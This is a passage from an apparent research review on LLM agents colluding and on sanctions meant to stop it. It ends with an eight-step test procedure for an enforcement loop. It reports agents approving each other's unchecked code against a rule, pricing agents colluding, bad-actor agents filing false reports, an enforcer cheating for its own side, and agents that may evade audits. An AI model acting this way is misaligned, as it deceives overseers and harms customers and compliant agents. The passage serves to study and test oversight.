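Two later experiments come closer to testing a complete loop. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code under a rule that they could approve work only after seeing its complete log. The log was always too large for their message channel, so agents could comply only by rejecting the work. But they earned 10 points for each correct judgement, so approving usually earned them points. Once a pair had settled into approving each other's work, Cahyono deducted 10 points for each approval, either without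 explanation or with an audit message that named the violation.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two LLM sellers set prices for 300 rounds. Some read a warning that the market was being observed, but there was no penalty behind it. For others, a hidden regulator reduced profits by an amount that grew with past overcharging. These sellers saw only the lower profit, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had recognised a penalty.

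| Study and measure | No enforcement | Message only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahyono, GPT-6-Luna: episodes with collusion | 83% | – | 66% | 19% |
| Cahyono, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: same | 100% | – | 100% | 82% |
| Cahyono, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite: same | 100% | – | 98% | 86% |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1: overpricing (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 | – |
| *Institutional AI*: mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | – | 1.82 |

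None of the three studies fills all four columns. The two that tested a penalty without a message got different results. The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any of Cahyono's models, while Garra's hidden penalty brought prices close to the competitive level.

Much of the disagreement may be due to time, since Cahyono's agents had four episodes to notice the penalty and Garra's had 300 rounds. Cahyono's penalty was also barely large enough to make rejection the better choice. If a partner's work is correct nine times in ten, approving it earns 9 points on average and rejecting it earns 1. After the deduction, approval earns −1 and rejection still earns 1, a small difference to discover in four attempts. An explanation removes the need to discover this, but it decisively changed only GPT-6-Luna's behavior.

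Garra's ranking of penalties above warnings is less secure than the averages suggest. Each condition had seven runs of a single model. Prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs with a warning and three of seven with the hidden penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures in the table also come from a prompt that encouraged high prices. Under a second prompt, prices were slightly below the competitive level without any regulator.

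Written prohibitions can work much better than they did in the market experiment. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and close to cost. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that a similar instruction cut GPT-5.4's profits from 20% of the way between competition and monopoly to zero. The *Institutional AI* conclusion that prohibitions "do not reliably bind under optimisation pressure" is therefore fair for the three models in the experiment but too broad for language models in general. Newer models have since replaced all three, so anyone planning to build a loop today should first check whether a written prohibition is enough.

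### What the tiers leave out

The Oracle checks for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion tiers are based on the same two measures. Firms that learned to avoid triggering the Oracle would therefore improve their tier whether or not their customers benefited.

The average concentration in the governed runs is consistent with that worry. It was about 0.63, just below the 0.65 level above which a firm gets no relief from its fines. This could happen if firms diversified just enough to clear their status, but the runs varied widely, so it may be a coincidence.

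The profit figures raise a larger doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 a run. The paper reports this as a "profit excess" of 26.63 over competition, a figure obtained by dividing the profit from a whole run by the competitive profit from one round ($2,889) and subtracting 1. The appendix includes a notice from round 25, so runs lasted at least 25 rounds and the firms earned at most $3,193 a round on average. That is about 11% more than competitors would earn, whereas full market division would have brought 25% more. If runs lasted 28 rounds or longer, the ungoverned firms earned less than competitors would.

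The most likely explanation is that the firms split the market but produced too much to profit from it. Lin, Ojha and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment this one copies, also saw firms produce more than a monopolist would. Market division without high prices may still be worth preventing, because high prices could follow. But the tiers don't show that customers were paying too much before the loop or paid less after it. Total profit fell by 16% under the loop, though fines may account for part of that.

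The choice of outcome measure can reverse a conclusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, telling a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion cut its excess profit by more than half but raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90. The instruction looks successful if judged by profit, but the sellers had become worse at making money while charging customers more.

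### More agents, false reports and a dishonest enforcer

In the same paper, a language model acted as a "Warden" and fined the sellers. With two sellers, excess profit went from 44% of the monopoly level to 39%. With three, it started lower, at 15% before the fines, and was 31% with them. Both changes are within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that the Warden had little effect.

Its instructions help to explain why, since they asked it to fine as little as possible. The Warden took about 4% of profits in the two-seller market. Garra's hidden regulator took a similar share near the end of its runs, with a much better result. Garra's penalty followed a formula that charged more for more overpricing, so a seller could always reduce it by cutting its price. Fines that depend on a model's judgement give no such assurance. (The two studies also used different sellers, so this comparison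 is only suggestive.)

In larger groups, enforcement often relies on reports from other agents, which agents can abuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing and competing chatbots with 16 to 64 agents, and a fishery with 4 to 20. Half of the agents were bad actors. In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned the bad actors on unrelated harmful material, such as dangerous medical advice. At first, any report removed the reported agent from the simulation.

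The bad actors filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In two of the three environments, compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators. The fishery did better, probably because every agent there had an interest in reporting those that actually overfished. Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score that fell more steeply with each false report. At the same rate of removing violators, their best design removed half as many compliant agents as the original.

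Sanctions did much worse in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). The paper simulated a town of Grok agents that could steal, fight and set fire to buildings, and compared blocking crimes in advance with punishing them afterwards. No crimes occurred in any run with blocking. Punishment didn't change the punished agents' behaviour. In one study, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of that study's 57 sanctions, and offenders went on to target the agents that had reported them.

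That agent's prompt had pushed it towards crime, so the study mainly confirms that a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't respond to losses. Better evidence may have helped with the other agents. When victims could prove a crime from a signed record, 92% of reports succeeded, compared with 42% when they relied on witnesses. There were also fewer crimes with signed records in four of five matched pairs of runs.

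Hyland-Wood and colleagues also made the enforcer cheat on behalf of its own organisation. It let through 71 crimes by that organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. This result calls for caution because the researchers designed the shared-record system themselves, but they registered their plans in advance and reported every run. The *Institutional AI* log would not prevent this kind of abuse, although an independent reader might discover it.

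Agents may also fail to adopt rules they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write and vote on laws that imposed penalties or expelled members. Some of the fisheries couldn't support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group but voted them down, so an outer loop needs its own test.

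### A test procedure

The computing service's owner could test its inner loop in eight steps. The owner should choose the limits before the first run, because afterwards it is easy to find a measure that makes the results look encouraging.

| Step | What to run | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Audits, with no consequences and no notices | Violations stay below 8% anyway, so the loop has nothing to correct |
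| 2. Notices without penalties | Each agent reads its audit results and the quota rule | The full loop does no better than this, so the fines add nothing |
| 3. Penalties without notices | Fines with no explanation | Violations are no lower than at baseline after 50 rounds |
| 4. Delayed enforcement | The full loop, with sanctions 0, 5 and 10 rounds late | At the delay expected in use, swings grow or keep leaving the 2% to 8% band |
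| 5. More agents | 50, 200 and 1,000 agents, with a baseline for each size | The loop holds the band at one size but not at the size expected in use |
| 6. Independent outcome | Waiting times, which play no part in sanctions | Flags fall but waiting times don't |
| 7. Compliant agents | Scripted agents that never exceed their quota | The service flags them in clearly more than 0.4% of rounds, or they earn less than at baseline |
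| 8. End of enforcement | Audits continue but fines stop | Violations pass 8% sooner than the owner could repair a broken loop |

The fourth and last step is the full loop, with notices and prompt fines. Together, the four steps fill all four columns that the published studies leave incomplete.

The notices in step 2 shouldn't threaten fines, or the step would test how long agents respond to an empty threat. Step 3 needs enough rounds for agents to connect the fines with the overruns. Fifty should be enough, since an agent that overruns in every round would get about nine flags. If agents don't make the connection, the full loop could still work, but its fines would work only with an explanation, so a broken notice system would make them ineffective too.

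Every population size needs its own baseline. In the Warden experiment, adding a third seller by itself cut excess profit from 44% to 15%, and without a new baseline the owner might attribute such a drop to the loop. Larger populations can also overwhelm the reviewer, who receives about 13 flags a round when 5% of 1,000 agents are in violation.

In step 7, the 20 scripted agents should collect about 40 false flags over 500 rounds. More than about 53 would suggest that the false alarm rate is higher than assumed. Scripted agents are useful because they are known to be innocent, whereas a language model that appears compliant may be evading the audits. The market experiment had no such control. Its designers chose thresholds that should produce few false alarms, but including a firm programmed to compete would have shown how often the Oracle flagged an innocent firm.

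The number of runs matters more than the number of agents in each, because agents in the same run influence one another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the owner needs about 64 runs per condition. With seven runs, as in Garra's study, the owner can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

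Researchers have studied the last step, ending enforcement, the least. According to *PAVE* (2026), earlier experiments on authority among language-model agents had not examined what happens to compliance when enforcement ends partway through a simulation. *PAVE* builds into its model a lingering influence of authority after enforcement stops, so it can't show whether ordinary agents would behave the same way.

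Cahyono did test the reverse case, in which the reward for breaking a rule ends. Even after agents read that the reward had stopped, pairs kept breaking the rule in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories stopped the violations every time. Replacing one agent stopped the collusion, but the remaining agent kept approving work it hadn't properly checked. These agents' behavior depended at least as much on their records of past interactions as on current payoffs.

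If good conduct persists in the same way, a service might seem stable without fines until its agents lose their memories. The owner should therefore run step 8 twice, once with memories intact and once after erasing them. If violations return only after the erasure, the owner will need to bring back the fines whenever agents are reset or new ones join.
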